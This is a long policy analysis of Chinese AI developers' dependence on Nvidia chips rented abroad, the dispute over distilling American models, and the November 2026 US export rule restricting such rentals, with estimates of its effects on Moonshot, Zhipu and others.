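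But researchers need chips to find better methods, because they have to train models to test their ideas. Qian writes that chip shortages leave researchers at Chinese companies less free to experiment, which is one reason those companies struggle to recruit from the United States. Some progress that looks like clever engineering may therefore have depended on rented chips. American companies also benefit from better methods, so these can't explain a narrower gap unless Chinese researchers improve their methods faster or can copy others' discoveries.

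Chinese companies also had Nvidia chips at home. Blablová and Rahman found that more than 90% of 130 notable Chinese language models from 2017 to 2024 were trained on Western hardware. Chinese developers therefore relied on Nvidia long before the surge in renting, and a good model trained on Nvidia chips isn't in itself evidence that renting helped.

Companies in China have also built several large clusters with smuggled chips, including some with Blackwell chips, according to a Wall Street Journal report in Hindustan Times. Industry insiders told the Journal that these clusters are far from enough for the training Chinese developers want to do.

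Chinese chips probably contributed least to the leading models of 2025 and early 2026, because the top developers still used Nvidia hardware for the most demanding stages of training. Huawei planned to make about 750,000 units of its latest chip in 2026, far fewer than customers wanted. It installed many of them at Horinger, a data centre in Inner Mongolia. Horinger is one of the largest in China and has about 7% of the computing power of the largest American data centre.

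Because of these other sources, renting can't explain all Chinese progress. But Chinese companies would have had little reason to sign contracts worth billions of dollars for chips abroad if they had enough good chips at home. They evidently expected the rented chips to be useful, though much of that use may be serving customers rather than training models.

### The dispute over distillation

In distillation, a developer sends a very large number of questions to a more capable model, records the answers and any accompanying reasoning, and trains its own model to produce similar output. Developers often do this with their own models, to make a small one perform more like a large one. The dispute is about Chinese companies distilling American models without permission.

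In September 2026 Anthropic said it had linked nearly 200 million exchanges with its Claude models to suspected distillation by Chinese developers, including Alibaba, Moonshot and Zhipu, according to a Reuters report in The Business Times. Alibaba accounted for more than 151 million exchanges in three months, 80,000 Hours reports. OpenAI said it had stopped an attempt to extract its models' hidden reasoning and linked some of the activity to people associated with Moonshot, according to VOA. On 8 September the FBI, the National Security Agency and the US cybersecurity agency made a similar accusation against Chinese developers in general.

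In July, two months before Anthropic published its figures, Moonshot responded to earlier suspicions by denying that distillation explained K3's performance. It told China's National Business Daily that the gains came from its own changes to the model's architecture. K3 does have new features, including a different way of relating the words in a text to one another, but a model with a new design can still learn from another model's answers. Reuters' source contradicts the company more directly, saying that American safeguards against distillation had slowed Moonshot's work and that the company had begun distilling from Google's and Meta's models instead.

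Only Anthropic can see its customer records, and it has an interest in the outcome because it competes with these developers and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wants democracies to keep as large a lead in AI as possible. Still, OpenAI and the US government have made similar accusations, and Reuters' source appears to have inside knowledge. Moonshot and others very probably used American models' answers in training, but how much this helped them is much less certain.

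The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* argues that K3's weakness in cybersecurity supports the accusations of copying. K3 was third in the world on a general index, but it never gained full control of the target in any of the browser test's 41 tasks, while the best American models did so in 20 on average. A copied model might well have this weakness, because safeguards on the public versions of American models block many hacking requests, leaving fewer answers to copy. But K3 might also be weak in this area because Moonshot concentrated on other skills.

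If each exchange contained about 1,000 words, distillation from 200 million exchanges would yield about 200 billion words. That is about 2% of a ten-trillion-word pre-training data set, too little to replace it. But it is a very large amount for post-training, where developers use smaller amounts of carefully chosen material.

Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution similarly told VOA that measures against distillation mainly affect post-training and the smaller releases between flagship models, whereas limits on remote computing affect the large pre-training runs behind the flagships. A developer could therefore benefit from using rented chips to build a model's general abilities and American models' answers to refine them.

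According to 80,000 Hours, researchers estimate that China's shortage of computing power alone would put it about 13 months behind, twice the actual gap. The Institute for Progress estimated that distillation closes roughly half of the gap, similar to the effect of giving Chinese companies four times as many chips. This estimate is a useful indication of scale, but better Chinese methods could explain some of the same difference. Comparing the two countries' total computing power is also a poor guide to how many chips each country's best developer has.

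### What DeepSeek's record can show

DeepSeek offers a partial comparison, because reports and its own disclosures suggest it trained in China. It built V3 and R1 with H800s from before the ban. R1 came within about three points of the best American model in January 2025, before the reported rise in offshore training. In July 2026, Interconnects still treated R1 as the closest an open-weight model had come to the frontier before K3. A Chinese company could therefore build a leading model without renting chips abroad.

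According to Interconnects, R1 succeeded partly because DeepSeek released a reasoning model before many American companies did. That advantage was temporary, and the next generation of models needed more computing power.

DeepSeek-V4 is a less useful comparison, because DeepSeek may have trained it on Blackwell chips smuggled out of data centres in Southeast Asia. If it did, the company managed without renting but still relied on chips from the region.

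DeepSeek also differs from the companies that rent computing power in that it had an unusually good stock of Nvidia chips and engineers known for getting a lot out of them. Its results therefore can't show how Moonshot would have done without rented chips, or how much better DeepSeek might have done with more of them. A fair test would compare two similar companies that differed only in their access to rented computing, but no such pair exists.

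DeepSeek's next flagship model, V5, may be more informative because DeepSeek has been training it on Huawei's Ascend chips, according to the Journal's sources. If V5 matches models trained on rented Blackwells, Nvidia chips will look less essential, though V5 will still build on what DeepSeek learned from its earlier Nvidia-trained models.

### Signs of shortage before the US rule

Engineers at DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba told the Journal that a lack of computing power was partly to blame for repeated slowdowns in their research over the past year, especially in the release of new models. The newspaper did not name the engineers, and Alibaba declined to comment. Companies have a reason to blame a shortage when they fall behind, but these accounts come from three companies, two of which reportedly relied heavily on rented chips and one of which didn't.

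Moonshot ran short of computing power to serve its customers. It stopped accepting new subscriptions shortly after it released K3 in July 2026, and in October it apologised for limiting use after it released K3.1 Pro. This was a shortage for inference, so it doesn't prove that Moonshot lacked chips for training. K3 probably made the shortage worse, because it does more than three times as much arithmetic per word as K2.5 and its success brought in more customers.

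However, training and inference can compete for the same chips. In mid-November 2026 DeepSeek began limiting its chatbot, including the length of the documents it would process. People familiar with the matter said the company was moving computing power to training. A developer that moves chips from inference to training has fewer than it could use, and renting more would let it train models without limiting its services.

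ChinaTalk suggested in April that China might have ample computing power for inference but not enough for training, which needs the best chips. The limits at Moonshot and DeepSeek show that individual companies can run short of both, whatever the national total.

These accounts are the best evidence that a shortage of computing power holds back Chinese models. They suggest that a company benefits from having more chips, but they don't show how much its models improve.

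### How much would losing rented chips set a company back?

A simple formula gives a rough answer. Suppose the computing power a developer uses for training grows by a factor of g each year, and it suddenly loses a share s. It keeps 1 − s of what it had, and after d years of growth it has (1 − s) × g^d. It is back where it started when this equals 1, which gives

d = ln(1/(1 − s)) / ln(g)

If the computing power used for training grows 4.5-fold a year, roughly the historical rate for leading models, a company that loses 30% of the computing power it needs for training would take about three months to recover, and one that loses 80% would take about 13 months.

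The right value of g is uncertain, so the table shows three. The lowest, 3, is close to the growth from DeepSeek-V3 to Kimi K3, using the estimate for K3 above. The highest, 13, comes from figures that 80,000 Hours reports. If having a sixteenth of the computing power puts China 13 months behind, a year of progress is equivalent to about a thirteenfold increase in computing power. That rate is so high because it includes better methods, which let a developer do more each year with the same chips.

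| Share of training computing lost | Delay at g = 3 | Delay at g = 4.5 | Delay at g = 13 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 2.4 months | 1.8 months | 1.0 month |
| 30% | 3.9 months | 2.8 months | 1.7 months |
| 50% | 7.6 months | 5.5 months | 3.2 months |
| 80% | 17.6 months | 12.8 months | 7.5 months |

The two lower rates show how long a company would need to regain its lost computing power. The highest rate is a better guide to how far its models would fall behind if its researchers keep finding better methods at the same pace with fewer chips. If the loss slows their experiments, the true delay is somewhere between the columns.

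The formula also assumes that growth continues at the same rate after the loss. That is optimistic for China, because the Institute for Progress expected rented chips to supply more than 40% of the computing power China would gain in 2027. If a company can't replace that growth, the delay gets longer every year. The formula treats all chips as interchangeable, although a company that loses one large cluster may be unable to do the same work on many small ones. On the other hand, it leaves out ways to make up for some of the loss, such as moving chips from inference to training.

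The biggest simplification is applying one percentage to the whole industry. Rented chips were about a fifth of China's computing power in late 2026, so if every company lost that share, the delay would be only one to two and a half months. But companies' dependence on rented chips varies widely. Paul Triolo, of the consulting firm DGA-Albright Stonebridge Group, told VOA that Moonshot and Alibaba rely more on overseas data centres than other Chinese developers, which train on a mixture of Nvidia and domestic hardware. DeepSeek might lose almost nothing. Moonshot expects a delay of six months or more if it loses all its overseas computing, according to Reuters' source. At g = 4.5, the formula gives a delay of about six months for a company that loses about half its computing power.

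The gap between American and Chinese models would probably widen by less than the worst-hit company's delay. Epoch and CAISI compare the best model from each country, whoever makes it. If Moonshot fell a year behind its plans, a model from DeepSeek or Zhipu could take its place as the best Chinese model.

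## What does the US rule of November 2026 restrict?

The rule requires a licence from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) in two situations. A company needs one to supply advanced chips to a data centre outside the United States if the data centre will give Chinese companies more than a set amount of computing power. It also needs one for almost any shipment of such chips to Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand or Brazil, whoever will use them, unless the recipient is American. The rule doesn't ban Chinese companies from renting Nvidia chips. Its other parts deal with chip factories and designers and have little to do with renting.

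In the rule's text, the Bureau of Industry and Security calls the rental control "a logical extension of existing controls". It argues that rented computing power could train and run models for military and intelligence work, such as weapons development and cyber-espionage. The rule covers running models as well as training them, so it also applies to a cluster used only to answer users' questions.

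### A licence that depends on the tenant

Renting computing power moves no goods, so BIS regulated the chips. An exporter needs a licence if it knows the chips are going to a data centre that gives, or will give, Chinese companies computing power above the threshold. BIS also counts a change in a chip's use as a "transfer", even if the chip stays in its rack. If a Malaysian company imports H100s for local customers and later leases them to ByteDance, it needs a licence for the lease. According to WilmerHale, this applies to anyone who holds the hardware, including an operator that had no part in importing it.

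A tenant counts as Chinese if it or its ultimate parent is headquartered in China, including Hong Kong, or in Macau. ByteDance's Singapore subsidiary therefore counts, and so does the Malaysian company that the engineers with the hard drives set up. The rule treats about 20 other countries under US arms embargoes, including Russia and Iran, the same way. According to AnJie Broad, having a Chinese founder, Chinese employees or a minority Chinese shareholder doesn't automatically make a company Chinese under this test.

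The rule also covers customers who work for a Chinese company. If a Singapore start-up rents a large cluster to train a model for Alibaba, the supplier needs a licence even though the start-up isn't Chinese. The same applies if the start-up supplies models to Alibaba, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026).

### How low is the threshold?

The threshold is 12 million "aggregate TPP", which is the total processing performance of all the relevant chips added together. For Nvidia's two best-known types, that gives:

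12,000,000 ÷ 15,832 ≈ 758 H100s

12,000,000 ÷ 36,000 ≈ 333 B200s

The figure for the B200 comes from multiplying its published speed of 2,250 trillion 16-bit operations a second by 16. TechCrunch also put the threshold at about 750 H100s, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). A tenant with five of the 72-chip racks that Indosat bought for INF Tech would exceed the threshold. The abandoned AI Diffusion Rule would have let a customer receive more than twice that much computing power in a year without a licence.

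| Tenant and place | Chips | Aggregate TPP | Multiple of the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unnamed company, Kuala Lumpur | Up to 2,400, if H100s | 38 million | 3 |
| ByteDance, Norway | More than 2,000 B200 | 72 million | 6 |
| INF Tech, Jakarta | 2,304 GB200 | 83 million | 7 |
| Tencent, Indonesia (planned) | About 6,000 GB300 | 216 million | 18 |
| Tencent, Osaka | 15,000 B200 | 540 million | 45 |
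| ByteDance, Malaysia (Aolani's plan) | 36,000 B200 | 1,296 million | 108 |

The table uses 36,000 TPP for every Blackwell chip. Nvidia's published speed for the GB200 works out to about 40,000 TPP. With that figure, INF Tech would be at nearly 8 times the threshold, and Aolani's plan would be at 120 times the threshold if it uses GB200 racks.

A cluster of 757 H100s, just below the threshold, could still train a model like V3 in about five months, based on DeepSeek's figures. It could also fine-tune larger models or test new methods. But training Kimi K3, which took an estimated 1.9 × 10^25 operations, would take the cluster about two years at 40% of its peak speed.

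A landlord can't avoid the rule by dividing a large cluster between connected buildings. BIS adds up the computing power in "linked data centers", meaning sites that share resources, balance workloads and copy data between them as a single system. Two linked sites with 400 H100s each would exceed the threshold together, though neither would alone. According to AnJie Broad, sites under common ownership count as linked only if they also have a network connection and can work as one system. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) advises operators with several sites to consider separating the computers that serve Chinese customers from the rest.

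A Chinese company could still rent 700 H100s from each of several unconnected providers. It would need more than 1,300 such rentals to replace the roughly one million H100 equivalents that Chinese companies were renting in 2026, and it could not easily combine the chips for a single training run. Small rentals are therefore a more realistic way around the rule for inference and experiments than for training a leading model.

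The threshold is less clear when several Chinese companies share a data centre. If three of them rent 300 H100s each, each is well below the limit, but together they use 14.2 million TPP. AnJie Broad considers it unsettled whether BIS should count each customer separately or add them up. WilmerHale's description of the calculation suggests adding them up, which would affect many more landlords.

### What suppliers have to ask

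Suppliers can't avoid the rule by failing to ask who will use the chips. Under US export law, "knowledge" includes being aware that something is very likely. A supplier must find out what checks a data centre makes on its customers, including whether people or companies in China own or control any of them, directly or indirectly. It must also keep records of the answers. If the data centre refuses to answer or doesn't know, BIS will presume that the supplier knew of a forbidden use, unless the supplier resolves the doubt before shipping the chips.

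If the Jakarta sale happened today, Aivres would have to ask Indosat who would use the 32 racks. Indosat would name INF Tech, and Aivres would then need a licence. In a case like Megaspeed's, where the ultimate owners are disputed, a supplier might have to investigate the buyer as well as its customers.

Even when a sale needs no licence, the supplier must also warn the buyer that leasing the chips to Chinese companies above the threshold would require one, according to Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026). The buyer therefore can't later claim that it didn't know the restrictions covered leasing.

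These checks will be hardest for colocation landlords, who often know only the company that owns the servers. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing* (2026) warns that existing contracts may not give operators the right to the information they now need about their customers' customers.

### The exception for recommender systems

Chinese companies can rent above the threshold without this licence if they use the chips only for a commercial recommender system, such as the software that chooses videos for TikTok users or products for online shoppers. BIS says these systems don't pose the same threat to national security. The exporter must file a report with BIS to use the exception.

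The rule's exception covers only systems "exclusively designed and exclusively used" to rank, filter or suggest products, services or content. It does not cover anything that generates new content. ByteDance could therefore use a cluster in Johor to recommend videos without a licence, but it would need one if the same cluster also ran its chatbot Dola or trained Doubao.

That distinction is clear on paper but hard to check, because the same chips can do either job and only the tenant can easily see which programs are running. Switching from recommendations to training would be a change of use that needs a licence, but BIS could enforce this only if it found out about the switch. The exception could matter a great deal because ByteDance appears to be the largest Chinese tenant, and nobody outside the company knows how it divides its chips between the two uses.

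### Licences for five countries

The second licence requirement depends only on where the chips are going. It applies to Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil, which BIS says have an unacceptable risk of diversion. The 12-million threshold does not apply. A supplier now needs a licence to sell a Malaysian university a single server with eight H100s, and a Malaysian cloud company needs one to sell such a server to another.

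BIS will decide each application individually. It will consider US security, how well the country's export controls work and how closely its government cooperates with BIS on enforcement, according to a summary in the National Law Review (2026). The Commerce Secretary can add more countries. Under the rule, countries that tolerate evasion could also face restrictions on their own exports to the United States, or a worse position in the US export-control system.

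Companies with their headquarters or ultimate parent in the United States are exempt from this second requirement. Their suppliers must instead send BIS monthly reports listing the companies involved, the destination, and the type and number of chips. Microsoft can therefore keep equipping its Malaysian data centres without waiting for BIS, while a Malaysian competitor has to apply for a licence.

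The exemption for American companies doesn't cover the rental licence. Oracle can bring chips into Johor without a destination licence, but it needs a rental licence if it leases more than 12 million TPP to ByteDance there. A cluster used only for TikTok recommendations doesn't need a rental licence, but a Malaysian owner would still need permission to import the chips.

### The deadline for existing rentals

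Data centres that were already providing large amounts of computing power to Chinese companies when BIS published the rule have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence to continue. AnJie Broad stresses that they must have the licence by then, and that applying isn't enough. BIS's ordinary procedures allow it up to 90 days to decide an application, so an operator that applied in December could still be waiting at the deadline.

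Datasection's cluster near Osaka and Nscale's in Norway both fit the description of an existing service. The rental control applies in Japan and Norway even though neither is one of the five countries. Nscale's Indonesian site for Tencent does not fit that description, because it isn't due to open until early 2027. Aolani was leasing H100s to ByteDance before the rule, but it is unclear whether that would protect racks installed later. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer says the rule leaves open important questions about which arrangements qualify for the 90 days.

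The penalty is also vague. An operator that misses the deadline will "face future export restrictions", which could mean suppliers can no longer send it chips. WilmerHale points out that BIS doesn't identify the legal prohibition that these licences would lift. Chips already on a ship or plane on 19 November under a firm order still fall under the old rules if they are delivered by 21 December, according to Dechert's *New AI Export Controls* (2026).

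Some landlords may face penalties for what they did before the rule. BIS wants companies to report any past sales that broke the 2023 rule as BIS now interprets it. Under that interpretation, the sale to Indosat would have been illegal if INF Tech uses more than half of the computing power in the Jakarta data centre. Morrison Foerster calls BIS's claims about past rentals "contestable". A landlord that reports itself may admit to something a court would not consider an offence, but staying silent risks a harsher penalty if BIS is right.

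### What the rule leaves open

The rule's largest gap is that it doesn't cover chips that stay in the United States. It restricts only exports, re-exports between foreign countries and transfers within a foreign country. An American company can therefore install chips in Texas and rent them to ByteDance without this licence, as Oracle reportedly did before the rule. Some Chinese tenants could move from Malaysia to the United States as a result, if they can find space and are willing to work where the US government can watch them more easily.

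The rule also doesn't restrict the models trained in these data centres. It removes the AI Diffusion Rule's controls on model weights, so a Chinese company can still bring a model it trained abroad back to China. Weaker chips also remain available, because the rule covers only chips above certain performance limits. AnJie Broad's non-exhaustive list of covered Nvidia chips runs from the A100 to the GB300.

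The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has published little about how it will decide applications. It promises to review them case by case, which could mean licences for most commercial rentals or for almost none. BIS may not have the final say, because the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote and directed the rule, according to the BIS press release *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026). A fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations told Stan (2026), in *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*, "I have never seen a BIS rule that was not written by BIS". WilmerHale sees a split within the government over whether to issue the rule at all, so officials may also disagree about individual licences.

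The rule's legal basis is also uncertain, because BIS previously advised that renting was outside its rules. A company that rents out chips could argue that leasing a chip to a new customer isn't a "transfer" of the chip. BIS can reply that its rules have long covered changes in how controlled goods are used. A court challenge would be difficult, because the 2018 export-control law exempts decisions made under it from the usual court review of government agencies. BIS is accepting comments until 19 January 2027 and could still change the rule, but companies must follow it in the meantime.

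### What the Remote Access Security Act would add

The House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act in January 2026. By mid-year it was waiting for the Senate banking committee, according to Latham & Watkins' *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs*. The bill would give BIS explicit power over remote access through cloud services, so the agency would no longer have to treat a new tenant as a transfer of the chips.

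That would settle most of the argument about BIS's authority. It would probably also let BIS regulate rentals inside the United States, because a user in China can access a chip in Texas remotely, just as they can one in Johor. The bill would not ban any rentals by itself, as BIS would have to write new rules to use the power. Latham & Watkins expects the bill to make complying with export rules much more work for companies that use the cloud.

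If the Senate doesn't pass the bill before this Congress ends in early January 2027, its supporters will have to reintroduce it in the next Congress. Its provisions might become law sooner as part of the annual defence legislation, which may carry other chip controls.

### Should the United States restrict renting?

Supporters of the rule argue that renting defeats the purpose of the chip controls. The United States bars Chinese companies from buying H100s because of the AI models they could build with them, and a company that rents the chips for five years can build the same models.

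Opponents reply that ownership does matter, because the United States can cut off access to a rented chip. If Chinese companies depend on chips in Malaysia, the United States can threaten to cut them off during a crisis, but it loses that leverage if it cuts them off now. Oracle's cancellation of its Tencent contract shows that American pressure can work quickly. But the leverage weakens over time, because Chinese companies keep the models they have already trained. The United States could also keep some leverage under the licence system, if BIS approves rentals with conditions and can later withdraw its approval. The objection is therefore much stronger against refusing nearly every licence than against the rule itself.

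A related objection is that rentals give the United States information, because a cloud company can see how many chips a customer uses and for how long. A cluster in China is much harder to observe. American officials have often learned little from rentals, however, because some tenants sign through local subsidiaries and some landlords leave tenants' names out of filings. The new checks should give officials more information about the tenants who stay, but they will lose information about those who move to domestic or smuggled chips.

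The effect on Chinese chipmakers is harder to judge. A company that can't rent Nvidia chips has more reason to buy Huawei's and rewrite its software for them, which would help Huawei and make developers less dependent on Nvidia. But Huawei already has more orders than it can fill, so extra demand won't produce many more chips in the short run. The rule may speed up the shift to domestic chips, which Beijing and Alibaba had already begun. The longer-term risk is more serious, because secure demand would help Chinese manufacturers pay for new factories.

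China could also retaliate. In October 2025, less than two weeks after the United States extended Entity List restrictions to listed companies' subsidiaries, Beijing announced broad export controls on rare earths, metals used in magnets and electronics. A few weeks later, the two governments agreed to suspend both measures. Supporters of the rule can answer that China could make the same threat over any export control, including the original chip ban. That is a reason not to give in automatically, but retaliation would still do harm.

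The rule is hardest to defend against the objection that it burdens host countries. A Malaysian company with no Chinese customers needs a licence for chips that its American competitor can import without one. BIS can point to Megaspeed and to the smuggling of chips out of Southeast Asian data centres as evidence that the region needs closer checks. But smugglers can change their routes, and C4ADS has already traced shipments to China through India, which isn't one of the five countries. Unlike the rental control, which targets the customers BIS is worried about, the country licences affect everyone else as well.

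### How Nvidia and governments responded

In November 2026 Nvidia halted server shipments to Southeast Asia, eight months after defending its sales to foreign clouds such as Aolani. The rule exempts American recipients and lets others apply for licences, so it doesn't require a complete halt. But stopping shipments is the safest choice for a supplier, because it would be presumed to know about a Chinese tenant whenever a buyer failed to answer its questions.

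Malaysia, which had stressed its neutrality in 2025, told data-centre operators with advanced chips to follow the US rule. The government has a strong reason to cooperate, because BIS will consider its cooperation when deciding whether Malaysian companies can import chips. Malaysia's planned disclosure law should help show whether chips have gone missing, but suppliers may not learn from it who the customers are.

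BIS put Singapore on the same list as the other four countries, although Singapore was already working with the United States on the Megaspeed investigation. If BIS follows its own criteria, that cooperation should help Singaporean companies when they apply for licences.

China had already objected to American pressure on other countries during Malaysia's hard-drive inquiry in 2025, and the new rule clearly applies such pressure by threatening countries that tolerate evasion. Still, Guangdong's reported request that Tencent support Chinese chips suggests that Chinese officials may see some benefit in losing the rentals.

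## What has happened to Chinese AI development since the rule?

By early December 2026, about two weeks after the rule took effect, Moonshot had dropped a planned rental in Indonesia, Nvidia had stopped sending servers to the region and bankers were reassessing plans to finance chips for ByteDance. No report names a Chinese developer that has lost a cluster it was already using. Most claims about the rule's effect on Chinese models are forecasts, and many come from unnamed insiders.

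Under the rule, landlords with existing Chinese tenants have until 17 February 2027 to get a licence, so the early effects should appear in new contracts, loans and deliveries. Effects on models will take longer to appear because training takes months. A model release or delay in November 2026 mostly reflects what the developer did earlier in the year.

### Zhipu's late flagship

Zhipu (also called Z.ai) missed its planned November release of GLM-5.5, its next flagship model, two people familiar with the matter told Reuters in a story carried by The Business Times. The model has about 3 trillion weights, slightly more than Kimi K3. One of the two people said American companies' safeguards against distillation were partly responsible for the delay. Zhipu had hoped to finish training and release the model by the end of the year, but the same person said the new rule could delay it until the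 first quarter of 2027 or later.

The rule can't explain the missed November release date. BIS published the rule in the middle of that month, when a developer planning a November release would have expected to be almost finished. The rule could still cause a further delay, but it is unclear how. Until February, Zhipu can keep using any large cluster it already rents, unless the provider ends the lease sooner, but it may have been expecting extra capacity that now won't arrive.

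There is also less evidence that Zhipu depends on chips abroad than that Moonshot does. Zhipu trained an image generator entirely on Huawei's chips, and Paul Triolo of DGA-Albright Stonebridge told VOA that Zhipu has been working with Huawei on systems that use Ascend processors.

Zhipu has continued to release models since the rule. On 23 November it released GLM-5.4, which it built on an existing model with 750 billion weights. By Zhipu's own assessment, a new design lets GLM-5.4 match models with 2 trillion to 3 trillion weights. Work on the update must have begun before the rule.

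This doesn't quite fit Kyle Chan's expectation that the safeguards against distillation would mainly slow intermediate releases. Zhipu released its intermediate model, but the safeguards delayed its flagship. One company isn't enough to refute Chan, but its case suggests that the two causes will be hard to separate.

### How exposed is Moonshot?

According to *GLM-5.5 und Kimi K4 kommen wohl später* (2026), an article on the German AI site KIberblick, a Reuters source said Moonshot prefers to rent its training chips abroad, and The Information reported that chips rented abroad were decisive in developing Kimi K3. Both reports rely on insiders, but the Blackwell traces in K3's weights are consistent with their accounts.

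Moonshot has released a major model about every six months, most recently Kimi K3 in July 2026. Reuters' source said the company expects this interval to grow to 12 months or more if it loses all its overseas computing, because the capacity available in China could not make up the shortfall. Kimi K4 would then arrive around the middle of 2027 instead of January.

This is an internal estimate of the worst case, which may not happen. Some of the data centre operators Moonshot rents from might get licences. K4 might also have been late without the rule, because Moonshot planned it as a much larger model. In July, *Moonshot AI reportedly eyes more Nvidia Blackwell chips for Kimi K4* (Chen, 2026) reported that the company was already looking for more Blackwell chips to train K4. A second person familiar with the company told Reuters that safeguards against distillation had also slowed Moonshot.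 If K4 comes out in mid-2027, the rule may account for only part of the six-month delay.

#### The cancelled Indonesian cluster

Moonshot's clearest loss so far is a $150 million contract for B300 chips in an Indonesian data centre. Moonshot dropped the contract after the United States announced the rule, two people with direct knowledge of the deal told The Information. The provider, a Southeast Asian neocloud, planned to start service as early as 2027, according to The Jakarta Post's *Chinese AI firm Moonshot reportedly scraps $150m chip deal in Indonesia* (2026). The 90-day period would not have covered the cluster because it wasn't an existing service.

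Moonshot had agreed to pay about half the price, or $75 million, upfront, when such contracts typically require about 15%. The start-up probably accepted those terms because it had few alternatives. It is unclear whether Moonshot had paid the money or can get it back.

The number of chips in Moonshot's deal is not public. Tencent agreed to pay $1.2 billion for 15,000 B200s near Osaka, or $80,000 a chip. At that price, Moonshot's $150 million would have covered about 1,900 chips, which is more than five times the rule's threshold and close to the 2,000 to 3,000 that Unemployment Labs estimated for K3. The true number depends on the length of the lease.

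It would have been too few for K4. Suppose K4 needs three times as many operations as K3, about the same increase as from K2.5 to K3. At 40% of their peak speed, 1,900 Blackwell chips would take more than a year to perform them:

5.7 × 10^25 ÷ (1,900 × 2.25 × 10^15 × 0.4) ≈ 33 million seconds, or 386 days

Moonshot would have needed about 8,000 chips to finish training K4 in three months. The Indonesian cluster was therefore probably meant to supplement Moonshot's other rentals, or to serve users and run experiments, so losing it doesn't by itself stop the company from training K4.

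Other unfinished projects, such as Nscale's Indonesian site for Tencent, will also need a licence from the first day.

### What the larger companies have said

Executives at Tencent and Alibaba told investors in November that they expect Chinese AI developers to rely increasingly on domestic chips, according to *US chip restrictions cast shadow over Chinese AI labs*, an AFP report in The Straits Times. These statements are on the record, unlike most of the evidence about Zhipu and Moonshot, but they don't include an estimate of how much the rule will cost either company.

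Alibaba also expects its AI revenue growth to slow in 2027 and recover by 2028, according to The Business Times' *US blacklists Alibaba-owned company in setback to AI ambitions*, which doesn't attribute the slowdown to the rule. The article also reports that Alibaba is looking to its own chips to limit the rule's long-term effects. Alibaba has an advantage over Moonshot here because it designs its own chips and says it is already training the next Qwen model on them.

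For ByteDance, the rule has so far mainly affected funding for future chips, because bankers are reportedly reassessing their plans to lend to Aolani. Aolani said it was working to ensure it follows the rules, according to a Wall Street Journal report published by Hindustan Times. If the banks don't lend, ByteDance will keep the servers Aolani has already installed, at least until February, but may not get the rest of the planned 36,000 B200s.

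Nvidia's halt to shipments also mainly affects future capacity. According to TechSpot's *Nvidia reportedly blocks AI server shipments to Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Indonesia* (2026), in late November the company and its partners were still working out how to comply with the rule. A short halt would do little harm to Chinese tenants, but a long one would matter a great deal, because the Institute for Progress had expected much of China's growth in computing power in 2027 to come from rentals.

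Companies that build products on top of existing models have hardly noticed the rule. Jia Zijian, founder of the education company Inspired AI, told AFP that very few of them train their own models, and that those that do don't need very powerful chips. They can also use models that Chinese developers have already released.

### Will BIS grant licences?

VOA reported that BIS issued guidance on 1 December repeating the February deadline and the promise to consider each application separately. By 3 December no news outlet had reported that BIS had granted or refused a rental licence under the rule. The forecasts from Zhipu's and Moonshot's insiders therefore assume decisions that BIS hasn't made.

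Daniel Nishball of SemiAnalysis expects the rule to "close the door to most Chinese lab remote access". Jacob Helberg, the US under secretary of state for economic affairs, has been more encouraging about data centres in Singapore. He praised the country's cooperation and said that "trustworthy entities will continue to get access to American technology", according to The Standard's *US says Singapore can shape standard for 'trusted AI data centres'*. He was not talking about Chinese tenants, however, and a data centre owner could count as trustworthy and still not get permission to serve ByteDance.

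Malaysian data-centre operators may have a harder time getting shipments approved. The Straits Times' *Malaysia asks US for Nvidia chip buyer list to enforce curbs* reported that the trade minister, Johari Ghani, told parliament on 1 December that "we do not even know who is importing these chips", and asked the United States for a list. BIS considers how well a country's export controls work when it decides on shipments there, so this admission won't help. Johari urged data-centre operators to go ahead with their projects because the rule affects only the most advanced American chips, but those are the chips Chinese developers want for training.

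### What could replace the rented chips?

Chinese companies rented about 1 million to 1.2 million H100e abroad in 2026. The table compares this with the main alternatives except smuggling, with Huawei chips counted as Ascend 950DTs and licensed chips as H200s.

| Possible source | Approximate size (H100e) | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Huawei's planned 2026 output of its latest chip | 390,000 | Demand already exceeds supply |
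| Chips that BIS licensed for China, December 2025 to May 2026 | 880,000 | Beijing limits imports, and Nvidia has stopped shipping |
| Clusters that Moonshot sought in Europe | At least 18,000 | Large rentals there also need a licence |
| Rentals inside the United States | Unknown | Large clusters are hard to find, and officials can watch them |

The licensed chips would nearly fill the gap if China received them all. On 19 November, a US House committee published records of approvals for more than 879,000 Nvidia and AMD chips. But the entries are marked "Approved, not shipped", according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026). Only tens of thousands of H200s are known to have reached the mainland through approved channels since then. Beijing could increase the supply faster by letting in more of the H200s reportedly waiting in Hong Kong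 than Huawei could by building factories.

#### Huawei's output

Huawei's Ascend 950DT performs 1,034 trillion 8-bit operations a second, according to TecnoAndroid's Italian article *Huawei Ascend 950DT*. That gives it a total processing performance (TPP) of 8,272, or 0.52 times that of an H100, so the roughly 750,000 chips Huawei planned to make in 2026 would equal about 390,000 H100s. The whole year's output would replace between a third and two-fifths of the rented computing power, but only if Huawei sent every chip to companies that had lost rentals.

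A single developer's needs look much easier to meet. A Blackwell chip is about 4.4 times as fast as Huawei's Ascend 950DT, so the 2,000 to 3,000 Blackwells estimated for Kimi K3 equal roughly 9,000 to 13,000 of Huawei's chips, less than 2% of the planned output. Huawei could supply enough chips for a few flagship training runs, but not for all the experiments, smaller models and services that now run on rented chips. How Huawei and the Chinese government divide the chips between customers may matter as much to Moonshot as the total number made.

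The chips must also be in one place, and even Horinger, where Huawei has installed many of them, has far less computing power than the largest American data centre. Huawei says it can link hundreds of thousands of its chips into clusters that approach the performance of the best American hardware. That comparison is between whole clusters, and Huawei's rely on having more chips, so they use more electricity and have more opportunities for faults.

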